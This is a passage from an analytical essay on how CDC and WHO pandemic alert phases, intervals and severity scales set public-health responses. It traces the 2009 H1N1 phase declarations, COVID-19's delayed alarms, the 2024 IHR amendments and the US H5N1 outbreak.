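CDC thought that once the virus had spread to several parts of the country, states might not need to wait for a confirmed cluster. They could act on less direct signs, such as a rise in influenza-like illness or hospital admissions.

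### From Alert to Activate in a Category 4 pandemic

CDC placed two preparatory steps before the measures themselves. On Alert, a state warns the people and organizations that it may soon need. On Standby, it begins the decision process and mobilizes staff and supplies. Activate means that the measures start. In a hypothetical pandemic with a fatality ratio of 1.5%, the steps would run as follows:

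1. **Day 1.** Health authorities confirm a human outbreak overseas, and WHO declares Phase 5. This is federal Stage 2. Every American state goes on Alert, and Ohio's health department warns hospitals and school districts.
2. **Day 20.** The virus is spreading in several countries, and WHO declares Phase 6. This is Stage 3. CDC's director designates the pandemic as Category 4, and every state moves to Standby.
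3. **Day 32.** A traveler in Los Angeles tests positive, so Stage 4 begins. No state changes its posture, because a single case is not a cluster.
4. **Day 38.** A laboratory confirms three linked cases in two Los Angeles households. California activates all the recommended measures, including school dismissal for up to 12 weeks. Ohio stays on Standby.
5. **Day 47.** Ohio finds its own cluster and activates the same measures.

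In a Category 1, 2 or 3 pandemic, each preparatory step would come later, with Alert at Stage 3 and Standby at Stage 4. Activation would still wait for the local cluster. States would therefore start preparing earlier for a more severe virus, but the threshold for activation would be no lower.

In this sequence, a state would need to know by day 1 that the pandemic was severe, because only Categories 4 and 5 called for an Alert at that point. But CDC's director would not designate the category until after WHO had declared Phase 6, on day 20. CDC promised frequent advice on severity from Phase 5 onward, so states would presumably have acted on a provisional category. If the virus had appeared first in the United States, the state with the first cluster might have gone directly to Activate, without any deaths abroad from which to estimate severity.

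The federal government could not carry out most of these measures itself. States hold most of the authority in public health emergencies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* explains, although Congress can attach planning requirements to federal money. The Government Accountability Office, or GAO (2008), reported that HHS had reviewed the states' plans in 22 priority areas, including the process for closing schools, and found "many major gaps" in 16 of the 22 on average. In March 2008 federal departments prepared for a second review with the U.S. Government's *Federal Guidance to Assist States in Improving State-Level Pandemic Influenza Operating Plans* (2008), which asked states to specify which organizations or individuals were responsible for each part of a plan.

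### CDC's intervals

CDC tried to fix the federal stages with seven intervals that follow the rise and fall of an epidemic curve. It tested them in four exercises in 2007 and 2008. The state triggers below come from *Key Elements of Departmental Pandemic Influenza Plans* (2008), a federal checklist. The national triggers come from the version that CDC adapted for the new H1N1 virus in April 2009.

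| Interval | State trigger | National trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | A human case of new influenza in the state | A human or animal case of concern anywhere in the world |
| Recognition | Efficient and sustained human-to-human spread in the state | The same anywhere in the world |
| Initiation | One laboratory-confirmed case in the state | One in the United States |
| Acceleration | Two confirmed cases with no link to any earlier case, or too many cases to manage individually | At least one state in five of the ten federal regions has reached Acceleration |
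| Peak | Over 10% of specimens from patients with influenza-like illness test positive in a week, or "regional" activity, or hospitals exceed surge capacity | At least one state in five of the ten regions has reached Peak |
| Deceleration | Under 10% test positive for two weeks, or hospitals are below surge capacity | Most states have reached Deceleration |
| Resolution | Only sporadic cases | Most states have reached Resolution |

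The intervals worked equally well whether the virus emerged in Texas or Thailand, and each state could move through them at its own pace. A state would activate its community measures at the Acceleration interval, when it could no longer contain the virus by isolating patients and tracing their contacts.

The national triggers determined what the federal government would do. At Recognition, it would begin manufacturing vaccine, even if every case was still overseas. The Acceleration trigger served partly to end measures that no longer made sense. At that point, the government would stop screening arriving travelers for infection and stop sending antiviral drugs from the national stockpile for containment.

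Because the national trigger for Acceleration counted regions, five states could meet it if each was in a different region, but all 26 states in the four regions with the most states could reach Acceleration without meeting it. This problem mattered less than the similar one with WHO's Phase 5, because each state could act on its own trigger before the national one was met.

A bigger difficulty was that the 2007 guidance and the 2008 intervals had different triggers for the same measures. Suppose Ohio finds eight cases in three households and traces all of them to one traveler. This meets the 2007 trigger, which requires linked cases in more than one household. It does not clearly meet the 2008 trigger, since every case has a known source and health workers can still cope. Two patients with no connection to each other or to any other case would meet the 2008 trigger but not the 2007 one.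 Both triggers have some merit, since linked cases prove the virus can spread locally and unlinked cases suggest it is already spreading undetected. But the August 2008 checklist called for federal agencies to align their plans with both documents.

In the April 2009 version, CDC dropped the test of two unlinked cases and kept only the test about resources. A state with few health workers would then reach Acceleration sooner than a well-staffed state with the same outbreak.

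The intervals also included a rule for standing down, which the 2007 guidance lacked. States would plan which measures to end at Deceleration and lift the rest at Resolution. However, Deceleration was carelessly worded, because a state could meet it through hospital capacity alone. On a literal reading, a state whose hospitals were coping might qualify while cases were still rising.

### Timing and strength as separate questions

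CDC kept the severity index, using the intervals to indicate when to act and the index to indicate how strongly. The same cluster in Ohio would lead to home isolation alone if the virus killed 0.05% of patients, and to school closures of up to 12 weeks if it killed 1.5%.

The American plans improved on a single scale such as the WHO phases because they supplied separate estimates of the probability p and the loss L in the cost-loss rule, so officials could revise one without reconsidering the other. If better data moved a pandemic from Category 4 to Category 2, Ohio could shorten its school closure without arguing again about whether the virus had arrived.

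The separation did not remove the need for early data on severity, though. A state has to choose a set of measures on the day it finds its cluster, and it can base that choice only on the severity category it has at the time.

CDC's April 2009 version warns that the triggers "should not be blindly followed in an epidemic" because the planning assumptions may prove wrong. It also calls the general framework more important than any individual trigger, since states differ too much in population and resources for one set of numbers to suit them all. This advice was sensible, since CDC had tried the thresholds only in exercises. But CDC set no deadline for deciding whether to follow a trigger and did not require officials to explain departures from one, so a state could let a threshold pass without ever making a decision.

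## How the triggers worked in the 2009 H1N1 pandemic

The first real test of these plans began in southern California. At the end of March 2009, two children in neighboring counties fell ill with influenza and soon recovered, but laboratories could not identify the subtype. In mid-April, CDC found that both had caught a new H1N1 virus that seemed to come from pigs. Meanwhile, doctors in Mexico were treating severe illness in young, previously healthy people, and on April 23 laboratories in Canada and the United States showed that the Mexican and Californian viruses were identical. The early federal stages were supposed to start with an outbreak overseas, but there had been none, as CDC had feared when it drew up its intervals.

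### From Phase 3 to Phase 5

A committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, later reviewed WHO's performance and reconstructed the next few days in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). By April 24, Mexico had nearly 1,000 cases, mostly unconfirmed, and 59 deaths. The United States had seven confirmed cases. On April 25, WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, convened an Emergency Committee of outside experts, as the Regulations require. The experts agreed that the outbreaks were an international emergency but wanted more information before leaving Phase 3.

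WHO posted its new six-phase guidance online that same day, so governments had to follow a scale that few could have built into their plans. WHO reviewed 119 national plans from before the pandemic and found that 68% used the 2005 phases.

On April 27, with confirmed cases in Canada, Spain and Britain, Chan declared Phase 4. The main measure for Phase 4 was rapid containment, but the Emergency Committee advised at the same meeting that containment was no longer possible. WHO found another use for the antiviral drugs it had stockpiled for containment. The manufacturer, Roche, agreed to new terms, and by May 25 WHO had delivered the drugs to Mexico and 71 poorer countries.

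By April 29 there were 148 confirmed cases in nine countries. Chan consulted the Emergency Committee's chair, vice-chair and rapporteur, who agreed that the world had technically already reached Phase 5, and she declared Phase 5 that evening. Up to this point the declarations had lagged the evidence by a few days at most.

### Closing schools, then reopening them

On May 1, CDC advised communities with confirmed cases to consider closing schools and childcare centers for up to 14 days. Its 2007 guidance had instead called for waiting for a local cluster and letting the severity category set the length of closure. CDC now suggested acting on a single confirmed case, with a time limit that matched none of the categories.

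CDC improvised because it believed that closing affected schools would help while it learned how severe the disease was and how it spread, as it explained in a statement a few days later (CDC, 2009). The Pandemic Severity Index had five categories but none for unknown severity, which is the usual situation in the first week of an outbreak. A short closure that officials could easily reverse was a reasonable response to that uncertainty.

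Some districts went further than closing the affected school. Nogales, Arizona, shut all ten of its public schools after one student tested positive. By May 4, about 533 schools with 330,000 pupils had closed, according to the Associated Press article *Students Get 'Flu Days' Even as CDC Reconsiders* (2009). A day later the count had reached 726 of the country's more than 100,000 schools, according to the CIDRAP News article *CDC scales back school-closure advice* (2009). At the same average school size, that would be about 450,000 pupils.

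CDC withdrew its advice to close schools on May 5, four days after giving it. By then there were more than 1,000 confirmed or probable cases in 44 states. CDC's *Update on School (K–12) and Childcare Facilities* (2009) gave two reasons for the change: most American cases were no worse than seasonal influenza, and the virus was already spreading so widely that closing individual schools would do little to slow it. Closures also disrupted pupils' education and their parents' work. CDC now recommended that sick pupils and staff stay home for at least seven days, and that schools close only if absences kept them from functioning. Schools that had already closed could reopen.

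The Infectious Diseases Society of America defended both decisions, arguing that the first response to a possible pandemic has to allow for the worst case. That seems right about severity, which nobody could have known on May 1. The other reason for the reversal was easier to foresee. Many people with mild influenza never see a doctor, so by the time a school has its first confirmed case, the virus has probably been spreading nearby for a while. A single confirmed case was therefore a poor trigger for a measure that works only if it starts early.

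### Why early fatality ratios ran high

The Mexican figures of April 24 implied that about 6% of patients had died, three times the 2% threshold for Category 5. The deaths were real, but the figures missed most of the cases. Most people with a fever and a cough stay home, while those who die have usually been to a hospital, so early counts include most of the deaths but only a small share of the infections.

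The fatality rate depends heavily on the denominator, as a later study of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals shows. Fifty-eight of them became critically ill, and 41% of those, about 24 people, died. The last two rows of the table use invented hospital admission rates, and all four rows leave out any deaths outside the critically ill group.

| Denominator | People | Share who died | Severity category |
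|---|---|---|---|
| Critically ill patients | 58 | 41% | 5 |
| All hospital patients | 899 | 2.7% | 5 |
| Everyone ill, if hospitals admitted 1 in 20 | 17,980 | 0.13% | 2 |
| Everyone ill, if hospitals admitted 1 in 100 | 89,900 | 0.03% | 1 |

The same 24 deaths could indicate a pandemic as severe as 1918's or one milder than 1957's. Only the first two rows describe people doctors had counted. The lower rows require an estimate of how many people were ill at home, and nobody had a good one in April 2009. At St. Francis Preparatory School in New York, which had the largest school outbreak in the country, as many as 1,000 people fell ill but only 45 had confirmed infections. A single death there would have given a fatality ratio of 2.2% among confirmed cases and about 0.1% among everyone who was ill.

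Hospital figures were also hard to compare. Mexico and some other countries at first admitted every patient to control the spread, and some admitted all infected pregnant women. Countries with few beds reported low admission rates regardless of how severe the virus was. Fatality estimates made during an outbreak can also be too low, because some patients already counted as cases will die later, but in 2009 the uncounted mild cases pushed the estimates up by much more.

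WHO concluded on April 28 that it had too little data to judge severity worldwide. By May 11 it could say that, outside Mexico, the virus tended to cause very mild illness in otherwise healthy people. Serious uncertainty lasted much longer. In August, a council of scientific advisers to the US president published a scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 Americans would die, and the middle and upper part of that range was about five times too high. CIDRAP News' *Fineberg* cites estimates of 105,700 to 395,600 deaths worldwide, similar to the toll of a relatively mild ordinary influenza season.

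Even a correct fatality ratio would not have reflected the ages of those who died. In the United States, 87% of them were under 65, and the risk of death for working-age adults was 12 times as high as in a typical season. A scale that counts all deaths equally would rate this pandemic as mild, although its victims lost many more years of life than the death toll suggests.

### Twenty-four days at the threshold of Phase 6

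Phase 6 required a sustained community-level outbreak in a country outside the Americas. Over the weekend of May 16 and 17, confirmed cases in Japan rose from 4 to 129. CIDRAP News' *WHO is urged to go slow on declaring pandemic* (2009) noted that Monday that if these cases reflected community spread, the definition of Phase 6 had been met.

Health ministers were gathering in Geneva that same Monday, May 18, for WHO's annual assembly. Britain, China, Japan and Mexico were among the governments urging WHO to be cautious. Alan Johnson, the British health secretary, led the argument and asked WHO to consider severity in its decision, and New Zealand and Switzerland supported him. Southeast Asian governments had already asked WHO to reconsider the criteria. The US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, wanted more time before taking a position, according to KFF Health News' *Health Leaders Gather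 at WHA, WHO Encouraged To Rethink Pandemic Alert System*.

Johnson warned that Phase 6 could set off costly and risky actions, such as switching factories from seasonal to pandemic vaccine, for a virus that so far seemed mild. Mexico's health minister said that people assume a higher phase means a worse disease. Both objections concerned the consequences of the declaration and had no bearing on whether the virus was spreading in Japan. Chan replied that she would follow the member states' instructions on the criteria for Phase 6. CBS News reported in *Nations Urge Caution Over Flu Response* that "WHO bent to their wishes."

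On May 26, Keiji Fukuda, the WHO official in charge of health security, announced that outside experts would consider changing the phase definitions. *WHO may redefine pandemic alert phases* (CIDRAP News, 2009) reports that he asked what anyone would gain from another phase, since many countries were already responding appropriately. He said very large outbreaks in Japan or Europe, like those in Mexico and the United States, could be enough for Phase 6, which was a stricter standard than the written definition.

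WHO had a partial defense, because its guidance gave no numbers for "sustained" or "community-level", and 129 cases in one weekend are weak evidence of sustained spread. Fukuda said WHO was still considering what level of transmission shows that a virus is spreading in a community. This defense weakened as the weeks passed. By June 9, WHO had reports of 26,563 confirmed cases in 73 countries, including outbreaks in Australia and South America.

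The Emergency Committee discussed severity on June 5 and unanimously recommended Phase 6 on June 11. Chan declared it that evening, 24 days after the Geneva meeting opened, and described the pandemic as "moderate". WHO had never defined that word, and it was not on WHO's published severity scale. At a consultation on June 1, participants had disliked "mild" and instead discussed a scale that would have run from "moderate" through "aggravated" to "severe".

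### What the declaration set off

Some governments had signed contracts years earlier that would give them a vaccine once WHO declared a pandemic. Shortly before the declaration, Medical Xpress (2009) reported that a declaration would oblige GlaxoSmithKline to supply Britain, Belgium and France as soon as possible. The declaration could also activate national plans that included measures such as quarantines and travel bans, some of which WHO opposed. It changed much less in the United States, where CDC had said on May 5 that a move to Phase 6, the pandemic level, would not affect its advice on schools, because the phases measured geographic spread and not severity.

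The 24-day wait probably did little to delay the vaccine. On May 27, WHO's laboratories released the first virus suitable for making the vaccine, and on July 13 they released the materials for testing the vaccine's strength. The virus then grew poorly in the chicken eggs that most manufacturers use. The first vaccination campaign began in China on September 21. In the United States, the epidemic peaked in October and November.

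In France, state auditors put total spending on the vaccination campaign at €662.6 million, or €110 per person vaccinated, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper. Vaccine deliveries accounted for €382.7 million of this. These figures imply that only about 6 million people were vaccinated, in a country of more than 60 million.

The vaccine contracts were a bigger problem for this bill than the Phase 6 declaration. Governments had to order vaccine while severity was still very uncertain, and on the cost-loss rule an early order can be a good bet even if the virus turns out to be mild. But the auditors found that the contracts had no conditional clauses for adjusting to uncertain quantities and delivery dates, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. Trials later showed that most people needed one dose, not the expected two, which would have halved the requirement of any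 country that had ordered two doses per person. By 2010, France had 25 million doses left that would expire at the end of the year.

WHO scaled down its response when it declared Phase 6. It returned the work to its ordinary departments. It also stopped holding routine press conferences on the pandemic, which Fineberg's committee later called ill-advised. Phase 6 lasted until August 10, 2010, when WHO moved straight to the post-pandemic period. Some governments thought this came too late. Phase 6 was defined by geographic spread, which was of little use for deciding when to end it, because pandemic viruses usually go on circulating for years as seasonal influenza.

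### The dispute over the definition

For years, WHO's website had described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On May 4, 2009, after a question from a CNN reporter, WHO deleted those words without noting the change. The next day it added that pandemics can be mild or severe.

The Council of Europe, whose parliamentary assembly investigated the response in 2010, took this as evidence that WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic so that it could declare one without showing that the disease was severe. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the inquiry also concluded that conflicts of interest had led some experts to overestimate the danger, though it acknowledged that the risk had been extremely complex to assess. WHO answered that the deleted sentence was only a description and had never been part of the formal definition in its guidelines.

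But Fineberg's committee searched the 1999, 2005 and 2009 editions of the guidelines and found no such definition, only the conditions for reaching each phase or declaring a pandemic. WHO had, however, changed those conditions by dropping its 1999 requirement that serious illness and death be likely. The 2005 edition applied to new subtypes, and H1N1 viruses already circulated every winter, so on a literal reading the 2009 virus would not have qualified. The 2009 edition required only an animal virus, or a mixture of animal and human viruses, that could spread between people.

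The timing makes deliberate manipulation unlikely. WHO had been working on the revision since it issued the 2005 edition, long before the virus was known, and severity already had a much smaller role in the conditions by then. The critics had a stronger point about expectations. WHO had told the public for six years that pandemics were catastrophes, then declared one under criteria that ignored how many people would die. Governments had written separate plans for pandemics because they expected them to be much worse than seasonal influenza. If a pandemic can be as mild as an ordinary flu season, calling an outbreak a pandemic is not in itself a reason to carry out those plans.

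### What Fineberg's committee found

The committee had full access to WHO's internal documents and interviewed staff, advisers and drug companies. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, any decision. It also found that WHO had delayed declaring Phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable, although critics had accused it of rushing the declaration to enrich vaccine manufacturers. The 24-day wait supports this finding, since a company hoping for an early declaration would have wanted one in May.

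WHO had made these suspicions worse by keeping the names of the Emergency Committee's members confidential until August 2010, to protect them from outside pressure. Five members and one adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest. WHO judged none of these serious enough to exclude anyone, but published them only when the pandemic was over. The review committee also criticized Chan for consulting only part of the Emergency Committee before Phase 5.

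The committee called the phases "needlessly complex" and faulted WHO for having no consistent, measurable way to describe severity. Fineberg later wrote that decisions about the response "logically depend on both spread and severity".

WHO's *Report of the Review Committee on the Functioning of the International Health Regulations* (2011), a preview of the committee's findings, suggested reducing the scale to perhaps three phases and measuring severity separately rather than putting it back into the definition of a pandemic. WHO would define words like "moderate" numerically and practice measuring severity on seasonal influenza every year, so that it had working methods and a baseline before the next pandemic.

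### Indicators, measures and decisions

The indicator for spread worked well. Laboratories in the United States and Canada identified the new virus within about a month of the Californian children falling ill, and WHO could follow it from country to country almost daily. The main defect was that "sustained" and "community-level" had no numerical thresholds, which experts could have set beforehand. The indicator for severity hardly existed. Many countries did not routinely track severe respiratory illness, so they could not tell whether a full ward in May was unusual. Countries that did track it grouped patients by different ages and risk factors.

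A more serious fault was that governments had designed the measures for a different virus. *WHO's Final Report on the functioning of the International Health Regulations (IHR)*, a commentary by the European Union's disease control agency (ECDC), notes that national plans generally assumed a severe pandemic and lacked flexibility. Only about half of the countries in WHO's review had their own triggers. Some of the others started measures when the global phase changed, even though they had no cases. Britain had its own trigger and did better on timing, activating its plan around April 27, when it confirmed its first cases.

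Some of the failures were WHO's own, such as the secrecy and the partial consultation before Phase 5. The long wait for Phase 6 had more to do with the measures tied to it. Ministers who expect a change of phase to bring vaccine bills and public alarm have good reason to dispute the phase, whatever the evidence of spread. If the contracts had allowed smaller orders for a mild virus, Johnson would have had less to fear from a declaration. A deadline would also have helped. If WHO had been required to decide within, say, five days of the Japanese reports and publish its reasons, Chan would have had to state either that Japan's outbreak did not meet the definition or that severity had become part of the test.

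## Looser triggers after 2009, and their use in COVID-19 and bird flu

In June 2013, after the dispute over Phase 6, WHO published interim guidance that replaced its six phases with four and told governments to base their measures on their own risk assessments, whatever the global phase. It could instead have kept its scale and put numbers on "sustained" and "community-level". CDC rewrote its intervals along similar lines in 2014. Both agencies gave up some pre-commitment to gain flexibility. COVID-19 and the H5N1 bird flu that began infecting American dairy workers in 2024 have since tested that choice.

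### Four phases with no measures attached

WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management Guidance* (2017), a later edition of the 2013 text, defines four phases. The interpandemic phase is the time between pandemics. The alert phase begins when an influenza virus of a new subtype infects people. The pandemic phase is the period of global spread, and the transition phase is the period when global risk declines and countries may scale back their response. The definitions don't specify cluster sizes or numbers of countries or regions.

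WHO stopped tying national measures to its global phases mainly because a pandemic reaches countries at different times. When it released the guidance, WHO explained that the global phase is an average. During the alert phase, one country might be fully responding to an outbreak while another was still preparing. Another reason was that national plans had been inflexible in 2009. WHO also reintroduced severity by having the new phases take account of the disease that a virus causes.

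The phases are now separate from two formal decisions by WHO's Director-General: determining under the International Health Regulations that an event is a public health emergency of international concern, and declaring a pandemic. Either decision can still bring contracts or regulatory powers into force. A government whose vaccine order depends on a pandemic declaration would therefore have the same reason to resist one as ministers had in May 2009.

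The alert phase is also too broad to guide decisions. A single farmer with a new virus would meet its definition, and so does H5N1, which infected 1,022 people worldwide between 1997 and June 2026, according to CDC's *Global Summary of Human Cases of H5N1 Bird Flu* (2026).

### Britain prepares the measures and leaves the triggers open

The United Kingdom has gone further in the same direction. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*, published in March 2026, replaces a 2011 influenza strategy and covers five routes of transmission, including touch and insect bites. The department describes it as a strategy for building capabilities, meaning equipment, skilled people and infrastructure, and says it is not a plan for responding to a pandemic. Operational plans are to follow separately.

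Much of the promised work concerns response measures. The government will draft a modular "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" by March 2027, from which ministers could pick the powers that suit a particular disease. It will also prepare a catalog of options, from better ventilation to stay-at-home advice, with estimates of their benefits and harms. Departments will cost their response plans in advance. Officials would then have estimates of the cost-loss rule's cost C and share of loss prevented e before an emergency, which is more than British ministers had in March 2020.

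The strategy has much less detail on when to use any of this. A taskforce led by the Cabinet Office takes over "at the point a pandemic becomes a whole-system emergency", but the strategy gives no indicator for recognizing that point. The government is still reviewing the "transition points" between phases of a response, and a national exercise showed that decision-making roles needed to be clearer. An internal Cabinet Office document assigns roles and decisions, but outsiders cannot check whether it contains thresholds.

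DHSC openly accepts that acting early will sometimes mean a large response to an outbreak that never becomes a pandemic. Telling the public this beforehand is useful because it makes a false alarm easier to defend.

### CDC's six intervals

The 2014 American framework, by Holloway and colleagues, keeps more structure. It replaced the 2006 federal stages and reduced CDC's seven intervals to six. The actions in the table come from the framework and CDC's *Appendix* to it.

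| Interval | Federal indicator | Examples of federal actions |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | A new influenza A virus in a person or animal anywhere, with possible implications for human health | Score the virus, report any American human cases to WHO, prepare candidate vaccine viruses |
| Recognition | More human cases or clusters anywhere, and a virus whose characteristics suggest increased potential for spread between people | Score the virus again if findings change, evaluate vaccine manufacturing |
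| Initiation | Confirmed cases anywhere, with efficient and sustained spread between people | Consider declaring a public health emergency, consider releasing stockpiled antiviral drugs |
| Acceleration | A consistently increasing rate of cases in the United States | Consider community measures such as closing schools |
| Deceleration | A consistently decreasing rate of cases in the United States | Plan how to suspend community measures |
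| Preparation | Low activity, with some outbreaks still possible | End community measures, prepare for another wave |

Most of the numbers from 2008 are gone, including the 10% test for a peak and the count of federal regions. CDC did not say how many weeks of rising cases make a rate "consistently increasing".

The indicators for states also changed from 2008, when a state entered the early intervals once it had a case of its own. Under the 2014 version, a case anywhere in the United States is enough for those intervals, and the acceleration interval depends on the state's own case rate. Montana would therefore begin preparing if the first U.S. cases were found in New York.

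The wording of the actions shows where CDC still wanted pre-commitment. For the investigation interval, the appendix states plainly that experts score the virus, the government reports cases and laboratories start work on vaccine viruses. For costly or disruptive steps, such as declaring an emergency or closing schools, it usually says "consider". This roughly matches the cost-loss rule. But CDC again set no deadline for considering these steps, so an official could spend a month deciding whether to close schools and still comply with the framework.

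### Definitions that officials settle during the event

The initiation interval depends on "efficient and sustained" transmission, and Holloway and colleagues give example definitions of both terms. Transmission could count as efficient if at least 20% of people in affected households or institutions fall ill in more than two communities. It could count as sustained if the virus passes through three or more generations in more than one cluster. Officials would choose the actual definitions during the event, based on how the virus behaves.

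Even these examples leave room for dispute. Suppose investigators study 40 households of four people, each with one first patient, and 12 of the other 120 members fall ill. If the first patients don't count, the attack rate is 12 out of 120, or 10%, and the virus falls below the threshold. If they do count, the rate is 52 out of 160, or 33%, and the virus exceeds it. Epidemiologists have standard ways to calculate such rates, but someone still has to specify which one the threshold uses.

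The test for sustained spread also takes time. Three generations of transmission make a chain of four patients. If each infection takes about three days to produce the next, the chain takes about nine days, plus time for laboratory work and interviews. At the doubling time used earlier, cases would grow eightfold in nine days. The 2006 federal plan required only two generations.

It makes sense to settle the details late, because a virus that spreads mainly in schools might spread little in households, and a fixed household threshold would miss it. But officials would then be choosing the definition when they already know what response it will trigger, as in the weeks before Phase 6. A compromise would be to publish default numbers, such as the framework's examples, and let CDC replace them during an event if it publishes its reasons within a few days.

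### Scoring a virus before and after it spreads

CDC also adopted two assessment tools. One, the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool, is for viruses that do not yet circulate among people. It assesses how likely such a virus is to start spreading in a sustained way between people and how much harm it would do if it did (CDC, *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool*).

Experts score the virus on ten elements. Four concern its biology, three concern the human population, and three concern its ecology and epidemiology. A separate team scores each element. CDC then combines the scores with weights that differ between the two questions. If element k has score s_k and weight w_k, and the weights add up to 1, the result for each question is

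S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀.

The result falls on a ten-point scale, where "moderate" covers scores from 4 to just under 8. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a virus scores 5.5 for emergence and that one element has a weight of 0.3. If new laboratory results persuade the experts to raise that element from 4 to 8, the total rises by 1.2 points to 6.7. The evidence is now much more worrying, but the virus is still rated moderate. A trigger tied to the category would miss this change, and one tied to the score would have to allow for ordinary disagreement among experts.

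CDC has used the scores in decisions about developing, manufacturing and stockpiling vaccines, but no published score requires it to order a vaccine. CDC (2024) cautions that the tool does not predict pandemics or measure the immediate risk to the public.

Once a virus is spreading steadily between people, officials turn to the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework, which replaced the old five-category index. It separately rates how easily the virus spreads and how ill it makes people. The first assessment deliberately uses only two levels on each scale, low to moderate and moderate to high. When better data arrive, CDC moves to a 5-point scale for transmissibility and a 7-point scale for clinical severity, and plots the result next to past pandemics. CDC's *Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework (PSAF)* places the 1918 pandemic very high on both scales and the 2009 pandemic at moderate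 on both.

This is an improvement on an index that relied on deaths alone, though it could not have corrected the first estimates of 2009. From the early Mexican figures, officials would probably have put severity in the upper half of the scale. But their rating would have reflected how little they knew, and a second assessment would have followed.

The new framework, however, does not list measures for any of the 35 possible combinations of scores in its refined form, whereas the old index came with recommended measures for each category. HHS's updated *Pandemic Influenza Plan* (2017) kept both tools and the intervals. It acknowledges that the original 2005 plan had no specific guidance for a pandemic as mild as that of 2009.

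### COVID-19: 41 days between two alarms

COVID-19 is caused by a coronavirus, so neither WHO's influenza phases nor CDC's intervals formally applied to it. But the global response followed the same general design, in which WHO raises a global alarm and each government decides what to do.

WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international emergency on January 30, 2020, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. On March 11, 41 days later, he described the outbreak as a pandemic. By then there were more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries.

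Some governments used the interval well, while others took a few visible steps and then waited. The United States declared a public health emergency on January 31 and barred most foreign travelers who had recently been in China. But for most of February, it largely limited testing to people with a link to China or to a known patient, which made community spread very hard to detect. Italy sealed off 11 northern towns on February 23 but did not lock down the whole country until March 9. Japan asked its schools to close from March 2.

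WHO set up an independent panel at its member states' request to review the response. The Independent Panel (2021) concluded that the formal procedures for notifying and declaring an emergency had been much too slow, and that too many countries then took a "wait and see" approach. According to Gulf News' *WHO should have declared COVID-19 emergency sooner*, the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by January 22. The delay therefore included eight days before the declaration and most of the six weeks after it. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021) reported that many countries spent part of it competing for protective equipment and medicines instead of preparing their hospitals.

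The panel thought governments had not understood that the January declaration was WHO's highest possible alarm. Many acted only when they heard the word "pandemic", although that word had no standing in the Regulations, as The Conversation's *Too late, already bolted* points out. If this is right, the problem was largely how the alarm was labelled.

The timing doesn't prove it, though. By March 11, hospitals in northern Italy were overflowing, and ministers elsewhere may have reacted to that more than to anything WHO said. It seems at least as important that the January declaration came with recommendations but triggered no automatic response. Few governments had decided beforehand that an international emergency would mean, say, ordering test kits within three days or reporting on hospital capacity within a week. Even if they had understood the declaration better, most would still have had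 to work out their response from scratch.

Under the 2009 phases, WHO might have signaled a pandemic somewhat earlier. In late February 2020, South Korea and Italy both had large outbreaks. China and South Korea are in the same WHO region, so their outbreaks would have met the criteria for Phase 5. Italy is in another region, so its outbreak would have met the criteria for Phase 6. On that reading, WHO would have reached its top phase around February 23, about 17 days before Tedros used the word "pandemic". This assumes that WHO would have applied its definitions promptly, which it had not done in 2009, and that governments had attached suitable measures to the phase, though most of their plans were for influenza.

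### A new legal level, which the United States rejected

WHO's member states responded to the confusion over the two alarms by amending the International Health Regulations in June 2024. They added a "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing international emergency. The Director-General can declare one for a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
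- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid and coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The amendments took effect in September 2025 for the countries that had not rejected them. They finally give the word "pandemic" a legal meaning, and the phrase "at high risk" allows a declaration before hospitals fill up. But the conditions have no numerical thresholds, and a declaration does not require governments to close schools or take any other specific domestic measure. Governments may also treat the older emergency as a preliminary step and wait for the higher level, much as they did in February 2020.

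The United States is outside this arrangement. In July 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio formally rejected the amendments, arguing that they threatened American sovereignty. The US withdrawal from WHO took effect on January 22, 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. The country's position under the older version of the Regulations is less clear. A country can be a party to the Regulations without belonging to WHO, since in 2017 they had 196 parties and WHO had only 194 members.

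In practice, American officials have continued to report. Between October 16 and November 4, 2026, they notified WHO of three human H5 infections in Washington State through the Regulations' channel, according to WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026).

The US withdrawal from WHO leaves the American indicators formally intact because CDC's intervals do not depend on any WHO declaration, an unexpected benefit of the looser design. But the withdrawal may make it harder to get the data those indicators require. The federal indicators for the first three intervals refer to infections "anywhere in the world", and CDC's framework assumed that CDC and WHO would convene experts together to score a new virus. The reliability of such triggers depends on the government's access to laboratories abroad.

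### H5N1 in the United States since 2024

The American H5N1 outbreak is a slower and more typical test of the framework. The virus was found in March 2024 in dairy cattle, a host that few planners had expected, and soon infected a farm worker in Texas. By November 27, 2026, the United States had reported 76 human cases of H5 influenza in 13 states, according to the European assessment in Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026). Of these people, 46 had been exposed to dairy cattle, 24 to poultry farms or culling, and three to other animals, while the remaining three had no known animal exposure.

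The United States had 70 human cases of bird flu by February 2025, then none for about nine months. The next, in November 2025, was the world's first known human infection with a related virus, H5N5. Five more cases followed among dairy workers in Washington and Oregon in October and November 2026. One of the workers, who had underlying health conditions, died on November 1, the first reported death after exposure to infected cattle. Contagion Live's *Washington State Reports First US Avian Influenza Death of 2026* (2026) reported that bird flu had by then reached 33 herds in the patient's county.

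The table compares what changed with what the authorities did.

| Indicator | Change since early 2024 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Animal hosts | Sustained outbreaks in dairy cattle | Federal orders to test cows before interstate travel (April 2024) and to sample milk nationally (December 2024) |
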